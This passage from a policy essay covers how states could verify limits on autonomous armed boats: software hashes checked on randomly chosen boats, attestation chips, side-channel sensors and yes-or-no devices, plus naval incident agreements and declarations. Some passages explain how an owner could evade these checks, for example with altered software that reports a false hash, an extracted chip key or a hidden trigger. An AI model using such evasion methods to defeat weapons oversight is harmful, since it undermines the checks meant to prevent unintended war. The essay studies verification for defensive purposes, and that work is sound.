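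On the armed boat, the weapon's controls would be in a verification zone. Inspectors would trace every instruction that can reach the weapon back to its source. The boat passes if an order to fire can come only from a human operator through open code. If an order can also come from a quarantine zone, inspectors cannot rule out that AI controls the gun. To make this tracing manageable, all instructions go through a checkpoint, a short program that might accept coordinates from the secret navigation software but reject an order to fire. The monitor between a boat's complex controller and its firing circuit could serve as this checkpoint.

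Mittelsteadt expects states to keep the operating system secret too. That would defeat the scheme if the open and secret parts shared a computer, because an operating system can normally read and change any program it runs. The weapon's controls therefore need their own processor, or a kernel that inspectors can examine, such as seL4. Inspectors on the boat can also trace an order only as far as its antenna, and the console ashore may be passing on another program's proposals with nobody sitting at it. Mittelsteadt also acknowledges that engineers did not design today's weapons with such zones, that checkpoints may slow a system down, and that greater openness increases cyber risk.

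Inspectors could avoid reading code by looking for AI chips, which are built to do many simple calculations at once. If a weapon's controls contain no such chip and have no connection to one elsewhere, AI probably does not control the weapon. Mittelsteadt considers this a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, especially the small models that suit small drones. A rival worried about escalation would need a different test anyway, because a gun that automatically fires at anything approaching above a set speed can start a war without an AI chip.

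### Comparing hashes on randomly chosen boats

Once inspectors have read the code of the weapon lock, they need a way to recognise it later. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, provides one. The hash changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The widely used function SHA-256 gives 64 characters for a file of any length, such as the whole Book of Genesis in Mittelsteadt's example.

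Suppose an owner with forty armed boats agrees to such a scheme for the program that locks their weapons:

1. Neutral inspectors read the program's source code in a building the owner controls.
2. They watch the owner's engineers turn that source code into the file the boats will run, and compute the file's hash. Without this step, the owner could show them one program and install another.
3. The owner gives the hash to its rival, with a date and a version number.
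4. On a day the inspectors choose, they draw several hull numbers by lot. From that moment, nobody from the owner's navy may touch those boats.
5. The inspectors connect their own reader directly to the boats' memory chips, compute the hashes and compare them with the deposited one.

Inspectors need a separate device to read a boat's memory because altered software could be programmed to report the approved program's hash. Adding a fresh random number to each request does not solve this, since the boat could store an unused copy of the approved program and compute the answer from that. The device has to copy everything in memory, and inspectors have to check that no second computer is wired to the firing circuit.

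How often a random draw catches a cheat depends on how many boats the cheat has altered. If the fleet has *N* boats, *k* of them are altered and the inspectors examine *n*, the chance of finding at least one altered boat is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* boats from *a*. For a fleet of forty, this gives:

| Altered boats | Inspect 5 | Inspect 10 | Inspect 20 |
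|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |

Inspecting a small sample of boats will probably expose a change made across the whole fleet, but it can easily miss a single altered boat. Repeated inspections are more likely to find one. If four boats stay altered for a year, inspecting five boats each month will almost certainly catch at least one of them. But an owner who has an hour alone with the chosen boats can restore the approved software on all of them, so the ban on touching them has to start as soon as they are chosen. Boats on patrol are harder to inspect because inspectors can reach them only when they return. The owner would have to let inspectors meet them at the pier before its own technicians did.

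### What a match leaves open

If the hashes match, the boat carries the file that the inspectors approved, but that file may still be dangerous. If the inspectors missed a fault, all forty boats will pass with the same fault. Someone may also have hidden a trigger in the code, such as a line that disables the lock after a certain radio message. A skilled programmer can make such a line look like an ordinary mistake.

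The boat's behaviour also depends on its settings. The same approved program could hold fire with one map and shoot with another, so the deposit has to cover the settings that matter, such as the maximum duration of an officer's approval. Settings that change with each patrol, such as the patrol area, can't have a fixed hash, but the program can enforce outer limits on them, which inspectors check once. Software that learns while at sea keeps changing, so its hash soon stops matching. An owner that wants its targeting software included has to stop it learning between updates.

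Short files need extra protection. If a settings file contains only a two-digit firing distance, a rival can compute the hashes of all hundred possibilities and see which one matches. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the hash, and showing that number only to the inspectors.

Updates are the main practical difficulty. Every change to the program changes its hash, so the inspectors have to review the new version. Suppose the owner updates its boats once a month and a review takes three weeks. If the owner installs each version immediately, the boats run reviewed software for only about one week in four. If it waits for the review, it may have to leave a known security hole open for three weeks, which makes hijacking more likely. The two governments could allow emergency repairs with a review afterwards, but a government that wanted to cheat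 would describe its change as an emergency repair.

As with test records, it helps to keep the lock separate from the targeting software, change the lock rarely and inspect only the lock. The owner should deposit a new hash before installing a new version, and both sides should accept the old and new hashes while the fleet is being updated. Timing also matters, because a rival that sees forty boats change their lock software during a crisis may conclude that the owner is preparing to attack.

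### Watching the software between inspections

Inspectors who visit once a month can't check what software the boat runs between visits, but attestation could give the rival more frequent evidence. The boat would carry a trusted chip with a secret key that never leaves it. As the computer starts, the chip records a hash of each piece of software before that software runs. When the rival's inspectors send a fresh random number, the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes. The signature shows that the report came from that chip, and the random number shows that the chip signed it after the inspectors' request.

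*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes three standard roles: an attester that produces the evidence, a verifier that checks it and a relying party that acts on the result. Here the boat would be the attester, a neutral body would be the verifier and the rival government would be the relying party. The paper warns that governing an AI agent requires knowing what it can do, as well as that it runs on verified hardware.

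Attestation works well when a company wants to check its own servers, but it is harder when the device belongs to a hostile state with its own chip laboratories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers can learn secrets from protected chips by measuring their power use and timing, and that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware is broken, the hardware has to be replaced. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the key from a chip that reports its location can fake that location. An owner that extracted a boat's key could fake a clean software report in the same way.

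The two governments must also agree on who makes the chip. The rival would suspect a chip made in the owner's country, and the owner would fear a back door in one made by the rival. Publishing the design jointly and taking random samples apart under a microscope would reduce the suspicion but not remove it. The boat should send its reports only when it is in port, since transmitting regularly from sea would give away its position.

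Mittelsteadt suggests a method that needs no trusted chip. Running computers give off faint electromagnetic signals whose pattern depends on the program. A sensor on the boat could be trained to recognise the patterns of the approved software and report unfamiliar ones. Researchers with DARPA funding used a nearly identical method to detect malware, and caught it more than 99 percent of the time. Detection would be harder at sea, because radar, jamming and the ageing of the chips all affect the signals. Even if each sensor raised a false alarm on only one day in a hundred, a fleet of forty boats would produce one every two or three days. The owner would also have good reason to refuse the sensors, since spies can use the same signals to learn what a computer is processing.

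### Neutral inspectors and yes-or-no answers

Neutral inspectors who report only whether the owner complied might solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, but like a neutral testing body, they need the trust of both governments. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives an owner reason to distrust them. Software increases the risk of a leak, because an inspector can remember a serious flaw and describe it in a single sentence.

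Scientists who work on warhead verification have tried to automate the most sensitive step. A detector measures a warhead's radiation, a sealed computer compares the reading with an agreed standard, and the inspectors see only a green or a red light. Such a device on the *Slava* in 1989 would have shown the American visitors only whether the warhead met the standard, instead of giving them a recording to study at home.

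The host needs to be sure that the device does not store the measurements, and the inspectors need to be sure that the host has not rigged it to give a passing result. One way to satisfy both is to build several identical copies from simple parts and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Altmann suggests that states could develop checks for autonomous weapons together, as Britain and Norway did for warheads.

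For the weapon lock, a yes-or-no device could compute the hash of a boat's software and show only whether it matched a reference hash. A more ambitious device could run the owner's secret targeting software through thousands of simulated encounters and report whether it ever tried to fire without an officer's approval. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for testing AI models, in which a protected part of a chip runs only code that both sides have approved, and neither side sees the other's secrets. They caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

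Even yes-or-no answers can give away secrets if the rival chooses the questions. Suppose the boat treats vessels within a certain distance as threats, and that distance is between zero and 1,024 metres. A rival could ask whether the boat reacts at 512 metres, then halve the remaining range with each question. After ten answers, the rival would know the distance to within a metre. The two sides should therefore agree on the whole list of tests beforehand and have the device give a single answer for all of them.

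The device also needs something definite to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent, and research into how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. A device can check whether two files match or whether a boat fired in a simulation, but nobody knows how to build one that shows green only if the boat will avoid escalating an unfamiliar crisis.

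### Whether autonomy can be verified at all

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, judged that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* quotes this judgment and the commission's call for the United States to develop the technology that verification would need. The commission also did not want a ban, because it thought a treaty would deny the United States and its allies the benefit of such weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Altmann observes that governments have sometimes used alleged unverifiability as a pretext for opposing arms control, but the commission's technical judgment may still be right.

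Altmann accepts much of the commission's doubt. He considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack on its own. An outright ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, since inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts, but around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. The verification he considers possible comes after an attack, when inspectors could examine protected records to see whether a human had controlled it. A rival that fears the first shot still needs some answer to the commission's doubt about what a weapon could do, because Altmann's evidence would be available only after the weapon had fired.

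Mittelsteadt adopts a practical standard from Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator. A state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The INF inspections had a good chance of meeting this standard because building a useful number of missiles takes a long time. Limits that exist only in software don't meet it, because an owner could change all forty boats overnight and a monthly inspection might not discover this until weeks after the attack.

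The owner can give its rival more time by putting the limit in hardware. Suppose the weapon lock is a sealed module in the firing circuit, and a shipyard needs two days to remove it from each boat. A single yard would need 80 days for the whole fleet of 40. After a month it would have altered 15 boats, and a random inspection of five boats would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Using more yards would speed up the work but also give spies and satellites more to notice. The commission's judgment is therefore right about software that an owner can replace overnight, but too sweeping about locks that take months to remove from a fleet. CNAS (2022) similarly concluded that AI arms control will be difficult but may be possible in some cases under the right conditions.

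Research on verifying AI agreements has grown since then, but most of it concerns data centres and large models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. The layers include security features in the chips, devices that tap the network or measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does not cover ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips, the kind of hardware a small drone might carry.

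A data centre is easier to inspect than an autonomous boat because it stays in one place, uses a great deal of electricity and contains chips that inspectors can count. A boat's computer may be no bigger than a book. Some ideas for monitoring data centres still apply to boats. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The wire to a boat's firing circuit is a similar bottleneck and carries much less data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that one family of protected chips, from the British designer Arm, could help monitor AI on small devices outside data centres.

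Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal a secret software change without new technology, because somebody has to load the software onto the boats. But Baker and colleagues caution that such methods depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Building a banned missile takes a factory full of workers, any of whom might talk, whereas a handful of trusted technicians could change the boats' software. If the boats had a lock that took a shipyard months to remove across the fleet, many more people would have to keep quiet.

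American and Chinese researchers have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers what the two countries could check about each other's most advanced models, though it is not about weapons. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear history to argue that technical preparation should start even when a political opening seems unlikely. Two navies could start with unarmed boats and a lock that contains no secrets. Each could try to sneak altered software past the other's inspectors, so that both would learn how often the method fails before they relied on it.

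## Declarations, notifications and rules of conduct for uncrewed forces

In their 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre see an advantage in rules of conduct over limits on software, because other states can watch what an autonomous craft does even if they never see its code. An officer on a patrol vessel, for example, can see whether an armed boat half a mile away keeps its distance and gives way when it should, and whether it points its gun at her.

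A rule also gives the officer a standard for judging a boat's behaviour. Without an agreed distance, she cannot tell an attack from a routine approach when a boat comes within 300 metres. If both navies have agreed on a minimum of 500 metres, she knows that something is wrong, and the owner cannot call it normal practice. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, recommend applying this idea more broadly between the United States and China, through informal measures that address what forces do.

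### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other. Warships shouldered one another aside and aircraft flew mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes of the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Washington had proposed talks that March, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. After two rounds of negotiation, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Its main rules are:

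- Ships stay far enough apart to avoid a collision and do not disrupt the other side's formations.
- Ships that shadow the other side keep a safe distance and do not endanger the ship they are watching.
- Nobody simulates an attack on the other side's ships or aircraft, launches objects towards a passing ship or lights up its bridge.
- Pilots approach with caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
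- Crews use agreed international signals, including when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Each side gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two sides sent information about incidents through naval attachés and met once a year to review them. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says the agreement succeeded partly because naval officers, rather than career diplomats, ran it.

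The evidence that the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked is fairly good but imprecise. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, but it takes the figures from an earlier article and does not explain what counted as an incident. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of a history by the naval historian David Winkler, reports more than 300 incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, or about seven a year up to 2016, so the two counts must use different definitions. U.S.-Soviet relations were also improving in 1972, which would probably have reduced incidents somewhat even without the agreement.

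The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 was a harder test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, but according to Pedrozo they had no serious incidents.

The agreement also survived violations. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, USS *Harlan County* was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Washington said Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim the agreement had lapsed and needed renegotiating, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went to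 Moscow on schedule, though they declined the lavish outings.

Three years later Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, his officers raised it at the next review, "and those practices stopped." He had an interest in saying so. But he added that after Soviet complaints, the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. This is more convincing because he was admitting that his side had something to correct.

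The agreement covered only the high seas, and Air University's review of Winkler's book notes that the rules were unclear in disputed waters. The best-known clash of the 1980s took place in such waters in February 1988, when Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were sailing close to Crimea to assert a right of passage. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by Thomas Shugart, cites Soviet shouldering in the 1980s as an example of states violating such measures when they become inconvenient, but the agreement did not clearly apply to the 1988 clash. The same problem arises in a strait that two states both claim, where a rival most needs the rules to apply.

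The superpowers signed a second agreement in 1989, on preventing dangerous military activities, and *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* examines the two together. The 1989 agreement covered all their armed forces and dealt with accidental entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers and harmful interference with command networks. It also let the two sides designate "special caution areas". Most of these provisions would be useful in rules for uncrewed craft.

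### Why the accords with China achieved less

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular talks on safety at sea but did not set detailed rules for encounters. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing, and China held its crew for eleven days. The two countries held a special meeting under the agreement that September, months after an ambassador had negotiated the crew's release.

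In 2014, navies of the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary guide to signals and manoeuvres. Later that year the two governments signed a memorandum setting rules for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they added a supplement on aircraft. Yet Chinese warships came dangerously close to American destroyers in the South China Sea in 2018 and in the Taiwan Strait in 2023. Loke (2026) still describes the South China Sea as a place of persistent coercion, where forces operate close together and leaders may have little time to decide.

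Part of the reason is legal. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail freely, whereas China objects to foreign military surveys and surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast. A safe distance is hard to enforce when one side thinks the other's ship should not be there. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the existing US-China understandings ambiguous and voluntary, and lists terms that the two governments interpret differently, such as "due regard" and "peaceful purposes".

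Many of the Chinese vessels involved were also outside any agreement between navies. Pedrozo writes that Chinese fisheries and oceanographic agencies carried out the overwhelming majority of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009 two cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, stopped in front of the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* and forced it to make an emergency stop. A state could similarly evade rules for uncrewed boats by assigning the boats to a coastguard or a contractor, so the rules should cover every boat the state directs, whoever operates it.

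Shugart (2024) suggests a more basic reason in *Uncrewed but Confident*. He thinks Beijing deliberately makes encounters seem riskier to discourage American operations near its coast, and treats military communication as a reward for better behaviour. If he is right, an agreement that makes encounters safer removes some of China's leverage. The Soviet navy had less reason to want that leverage, and it gained prestige from being treated as an equal.

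Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, concluded that Washington should not offer China an Incidents at Sea Agreement. One of his arguments was that it would flatter a navy far weaker than the American one. China has since commissioned three aircraft carriers, so that argument is much weaker now, but his points about the law of the sea and civilian vessels still hold. There is some interest in China too. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's armed forces, argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as his example.

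None of these texts was written for craft without a crew.

| Agreement | What it provides | Gap for uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 (United States and Soviet Union, later Russia) | Binding rules for encounters, with annual reviews | It defines ships and aircraft as crewed. |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 (United States and China) | Regular talks on safety at sea | It has no detailed rules for encounters of any kind. |
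| Memorandum of 2014 and supplement of 2015 (United States and China) | Voluntary rules for ships and aircraft | It appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It discourages shining lasers at people but does not mention blinding sensors or jamming control links. |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 (western Pacific navies) | Voluntary signals and manoeuvres | It does not count uncrewed vessels as warships and offers no way to communicate with them. |

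The general collision rules for ships have a similar gap, because they require a lookout at all times. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization planned to issue voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in 2025 and binding rules in 2028, but both have been delayed.

### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. The Russians dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone, and then a fighter struck it and it crashed into the sea. Shugart notes that this would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew.

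Adding a few words to the definition of an aircraft would close that gap, but CNAS judges that confidence-building measures are unlikely to have prevented the collision, because nothing in them stops a state that wants to break the rules. American officials at the time were confident that the harassment was deliberate but unsure whether the pilot meant to hit the drone. A rule could have helped prevent an accidental collision if it had made the pilot or his commander more careful about how close to fly, but it could have done little about an order to drive the drone away.

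Nobody died, and the United States did not retaliate with force. But the lack of a crew calms a crisis only when the uncrewed craft is the one attacked. An armed boat that sinks a patrol vessel kills the other government's sailors, whether or not the boat has a crew.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 accord. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near foreign forces, especially at sea and in the air. It could also require states to share information about deployments in disputed areas, and give the two militaries a way to consult when questions come up. It would not have to be legally binding, but they think states should put it in writing so that everyone knows what to expect.

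They also draw on maritime prize law, which regulated the capture of ships in wartime from the twelfth century onwards. A privateer, a private ship licensed to attack enemy trade, could be out of contact with its government for months. Prize law set out which ships its captain could attack, how he had to mark his own ship and what he had to do with a captured crew. An autonomous boat beyond radio range is in a similar position, but its owner has to write the law into its software.

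Prize law broke down in the First World War because submarines could not follow it safely. It required them to surface before seizing a merchant ship, which exposed them to attack, and governments eventually let them sink ships without warning. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the best rules are ones that a state harms itself by breaking. A minimum distance between boats nearly meets this standard, because a collision damages both of them. A rule that boats must always broadcast their position falls far short of it, because an owner gains a military advantage whenever it switches the broadcast off.

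One proposal is to mark craft with paint, lights or radio broadcasts that show how autonomous they are. Its proponents admit that such markings are easy to fake or misread, since many systems change mode and even trained operators have misunderstood what their own equipment was doing. The temptation to fake a light that means "a human is in control" would be strongest in a crisis. A marking that means "this boat carries no weapon" would be more useful because a rival can sometimes check the claim through binoculars.

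They also suggest that a state could declare that its craft will fire only if fired upon. If both sides do this, neither side's boats should ever start a fight. The difficulty is that the rule depends on the boat knowing when someone has fired at it. Suppose that in each encounter each boat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking something harmless, such as a flare, for an attack. Over 1,000 encounters between two such boats, the chance that at least one of them fires by mistake is

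1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The other boat would then return fire, correctly following its own rule. Two governments that both keep their word could still end up exchanging fire, each with a recording that seems to show the other side starting it. A better rule would have each boat move away after a single apparent shot and fire only if a human confirms the attack. The owner might lose a boat this way, but that loss is easier to accept because nobody is aboard.

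The rule must also define an attack. The Russian pilots dumped fuel over the Reaper and then collided with it, but never fired a shot. An armed drone with a return-fire rule could have held fire or shot down a crewed fighter, depending on how its software defined an attack, which the two governments had not discussed.

### Shugart's measures for uncrewed craft

Shugart's 2024 report turns the general idea into specific wording for the United States and China. His main proposals are:

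- Each side publishes working radio frequencies so that crewed ships and aircraft can contact its uncrewed ones.
- Neither side blinds the sensors that uncrewed craft use to navigate, or interferes with their control links.
- Uncrewed aircraft fly in a way that minimises hazards to other aircraft.
- An owner has an agreed way to signal that it has lost control of a craft.
- In some areas, uncrewed craft operate only without weapons.
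- Neither side puts nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines.

Declaring the radio frequencies for contacting an uncrewed boat would be easy and useful. An officer on a patrol vessel could call the boat, and an operator ashore could answer her or turn the boat away. If nobody answers, she at least learns that the link may be down and can keep her distance.

The ban on interference is harder to accept, because a patrol vessel could no longer jam an uncrewed boat to make the boat's weapon lock. The two sides could allow jamming when a boat has come within an agreed distance and ignored a radio call, but jamming would make the boat harder to recall if its weapon did not lock.

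Unarmed areas would reduce both the harm from a malfunction and the temptation to shoot. Horowitz and Scharre warn that states most need such areas in the places they dispute, where a government may fear that keeping its boats out will weaken its claim. Shugart therefore expects the two sides to agree in advance only on types of area. One or both militaries would then announce particular areas when tension rises. This avoids a peacetime argument over a map, but it leaves the hardest decision until the crisis. An announcement could also look like an attempt to push the other side out. A statement in the agreement that respecting an unarmed area does not affect anyone's territorial claims would help.

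The nuclear ban follows an idea of Horowitz and Scharre, who would apply it to craft that are meant to return, such as bombers and submarines, but not to missiles. They argue that a crew aboard can still physically prevent a launch if the software fails or someone hacks the link. They wrote that no nuclear state was known to deploy uncrewed nuclear-armed craft, so most could agree to the ban without giving anything up. But Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and a state that fears losing its crewed forces in a first strike may want something similar.

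Under Shugart's scheme, either side can exempt its uncrewed craft from the measures other than the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needs. This right to opt out makes the package easier to sign but less reassuring, though announcing an exemption does give the rival a warning. The nuclear ban is the only permanent measure, and it is one of the hardest to check. Shugart lists the presence of nuclear weapons on an uncrewed craft among the things a rival cannot readily verify.

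### What happened when experts played it out

CNAS tested the proposals at a workshop in Washington in 2023. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the event from the perspective of someone who attended for Founders Pledge, a charity that had helped fund the project. The participants included current and former American officials, serving and retired officers, academics and specialists from AI companies. They criticised a draft of Shugart's paper and then took part in an exercise led by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution.

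The exercise was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft in the air and at sea. The organisers asked groups of participants to consider how the crisis might develop, depending on which confidence-building measures the two countries had adopted beforehand.

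Shugart concluded that the measures might do little in a full-blown crisis, because both sides could set them aside to use uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step that shows resolve without risking lives. But according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants still thought the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused, or agreed and then ignored them. American craft would then at least not add to the confusion.

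This was one exercise with invited experts, and its conclusions are their judgments. The Stanford experiment with 48 teams tried to measure an effect, but this exercise did not. The negative finding is probably the more useful one, because the participants had come to improve the measures and had little reason to doubt them. It suggests that rules of conduct help mainly by preventing the first incident, and that an owner should not count on them to stop a crisis that has already started.

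### Advance notice and observers

Governments can also tell a rival about an activity before it shows up on the rival's radar. If forty armed boats leave harbour at night without warning, the rival's commanders may put their own forces on alert. The commanders will probably just watch if the boats' owner announced an exercise a week earlier.

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states to announce missile launches have lasted and worked well. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1988 that requires at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. These agreements require little of each state and are easy to check, because a state's own sensors will detect an unannounced launch.

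The Vienna Document, agreed by the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and last updated in 2011, is the most detailed system of notice for conventional forces. A state must announce an exercise 42 days ahead if it involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and must invite observers if it involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A government that calls an exercise without warning its own troops does not have to give the 42 days' notice.

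These thresholds fit uncrewed forces badly. A few hundred people could operate a thousand armed drones in an exercise that the state would not have to announce. The document also hardly covers naval forces. A version for uncrewed boats would need to count craft, for example by requiring a week's notice whenever more than twenty armed boats leave port together. Small craft are hard to count from a distance, so the threshold would work best at a harbour that the rival can already watch by satellite.

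*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes extending other parts of the Vienna Document to military AI. States would voluntarily share their plans, budgets and doctrines for AI-equipped weapons, and could question one another about them at an existing seminar for senior officers. They would report hazardous incidents through their existing contact points. A state that fielded a new type of AI-equipped weapon would also demonstrate it to the others, as the Vienna Document already requires for new types of major weapon.

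Miotto, who works at the OSCE, leaves out the observation of exercises because he thinks states would find it too intrusive. He argues that if a neighbour sends an AI-guided drone to the border, a government will care more about why it is there than about whether its software works. That is plausible for an unarmed reconnaissance drone, but the government has to care about both if the drone is armed. It would learn little about either from a demonstration of the hardware in conditions the owner has chosen. Exchanging doctrine looks more valuable, because a rival could then compare how boats behave with a written rule on when they may fire.

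Politics also makes it hard to update the Vienna Document. Russia Matters' *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* called for an update after Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in 2015, but Miotto sees little chance of one now that the war in Ukraine has destroyed trust. Governments can also misuse notice. In February 2022, Russia described its troops in Belarus as taking part in an exercise, and days later some of them invaded Ukraine. Notice reassures a rival only if the rival can see that the forces are doing what their owner announced and go home on the date it gave.

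### Limits that a state declares on its own

A government that cannot get an agreement can still announce what its forces will do. Shugart would start with a declaration by the United States that its existing rules with China and the Code for Unplanned Encounters also apply to American uncrewed craft. He told Breaking Defense that the United States would concede little, since it would probably program its craft that way anyway. That makes the declaration easy to adopt but also a weak signal. China would learn which rules to expect, but little about whether the craft will obey them. Shugart also accepts that China might become more suspicious if Washington writes the rules first.

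The best-known national policy is the US defence department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A rival can learn from the directive who is supposed to approve a weapon, but not how a particular boat will behave, because "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the mission.

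At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, the United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The first version included a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other states endorsed the text in November 2023. Neither China nor Russia joined. Representatives of more than 50 countries met near Washington in March 2024 to discuss how to put the declaration into practice. At the follow-up to the Hague summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", again without China. That December the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general, asking states for their views but giving them no new duties.

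The most notable statement between rivals came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested a commitment like this three years earlier. They thought cheating would do little harm, because most states would sign only if they already intended to keep humans in charge. The statement therefore probably changed neither country's plans much. It also doesn't cover conventional weapons or the software that warns a president of an attack. Still, it is one of the few limits on military AI that both governments have endorsed, and their negotiators could use it as the starting point for a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

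UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, sees confidence-building measures as a flexible way to set rules of conduct, but says they cannot replace binding agreements. A government can issue a declaration within a week and withdraw it just as quickly.

### Making a limit hard to withdraw

A rival has good reason to expect a state to withdraw its declaration in a war. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend the island, because jamming would make communication with operators impossible. CNAS expects that, under the pressure of large-scale combat, the two sides would probably abandon any limits they had placed on themselves. A declaration can realistically offer only restraint in peacetime and some warning before that restraint ends.

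How much warning a rival gets depends on who can change the limit and how. The US defence department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself. A law passed in 2023 requires it to tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of a change, so a rival might learn of the new rule a month after it took effect. Either side must give six months' written notice to leave the Incidents at Sea Agreement. A government that wants its declaration to be more credible could include a notice period and ask its legislature to make that period law.

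If the limit exists only in software, the owner could still lift it in secret without observing the notice period. The promise to give notice is easier to believe if the limit is a physical lock and removing the locks from the whole fleet would take longer than the notice period.

Reciprocity gives a state another reason to keep to a limit. When one navy keeps its armed boats ten miles from a disputed line because the other does, it knows that abandoning the limit will bring the other side's boats closer the next day. A limit that only one side observes lacks this deterrent. A joint declaration with allies falls in between, because a government that drops it has to explain itself to those allies, but its rival has no restraint of its own to withdraw in response.

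Regular meetings also help. In May 1980, the US Navy had plenty of political reasons not to send a delegation to Moscow. It sent one because the review was already scheduled and was the one place where it could demand that the Soviets stop the violations it had listed.

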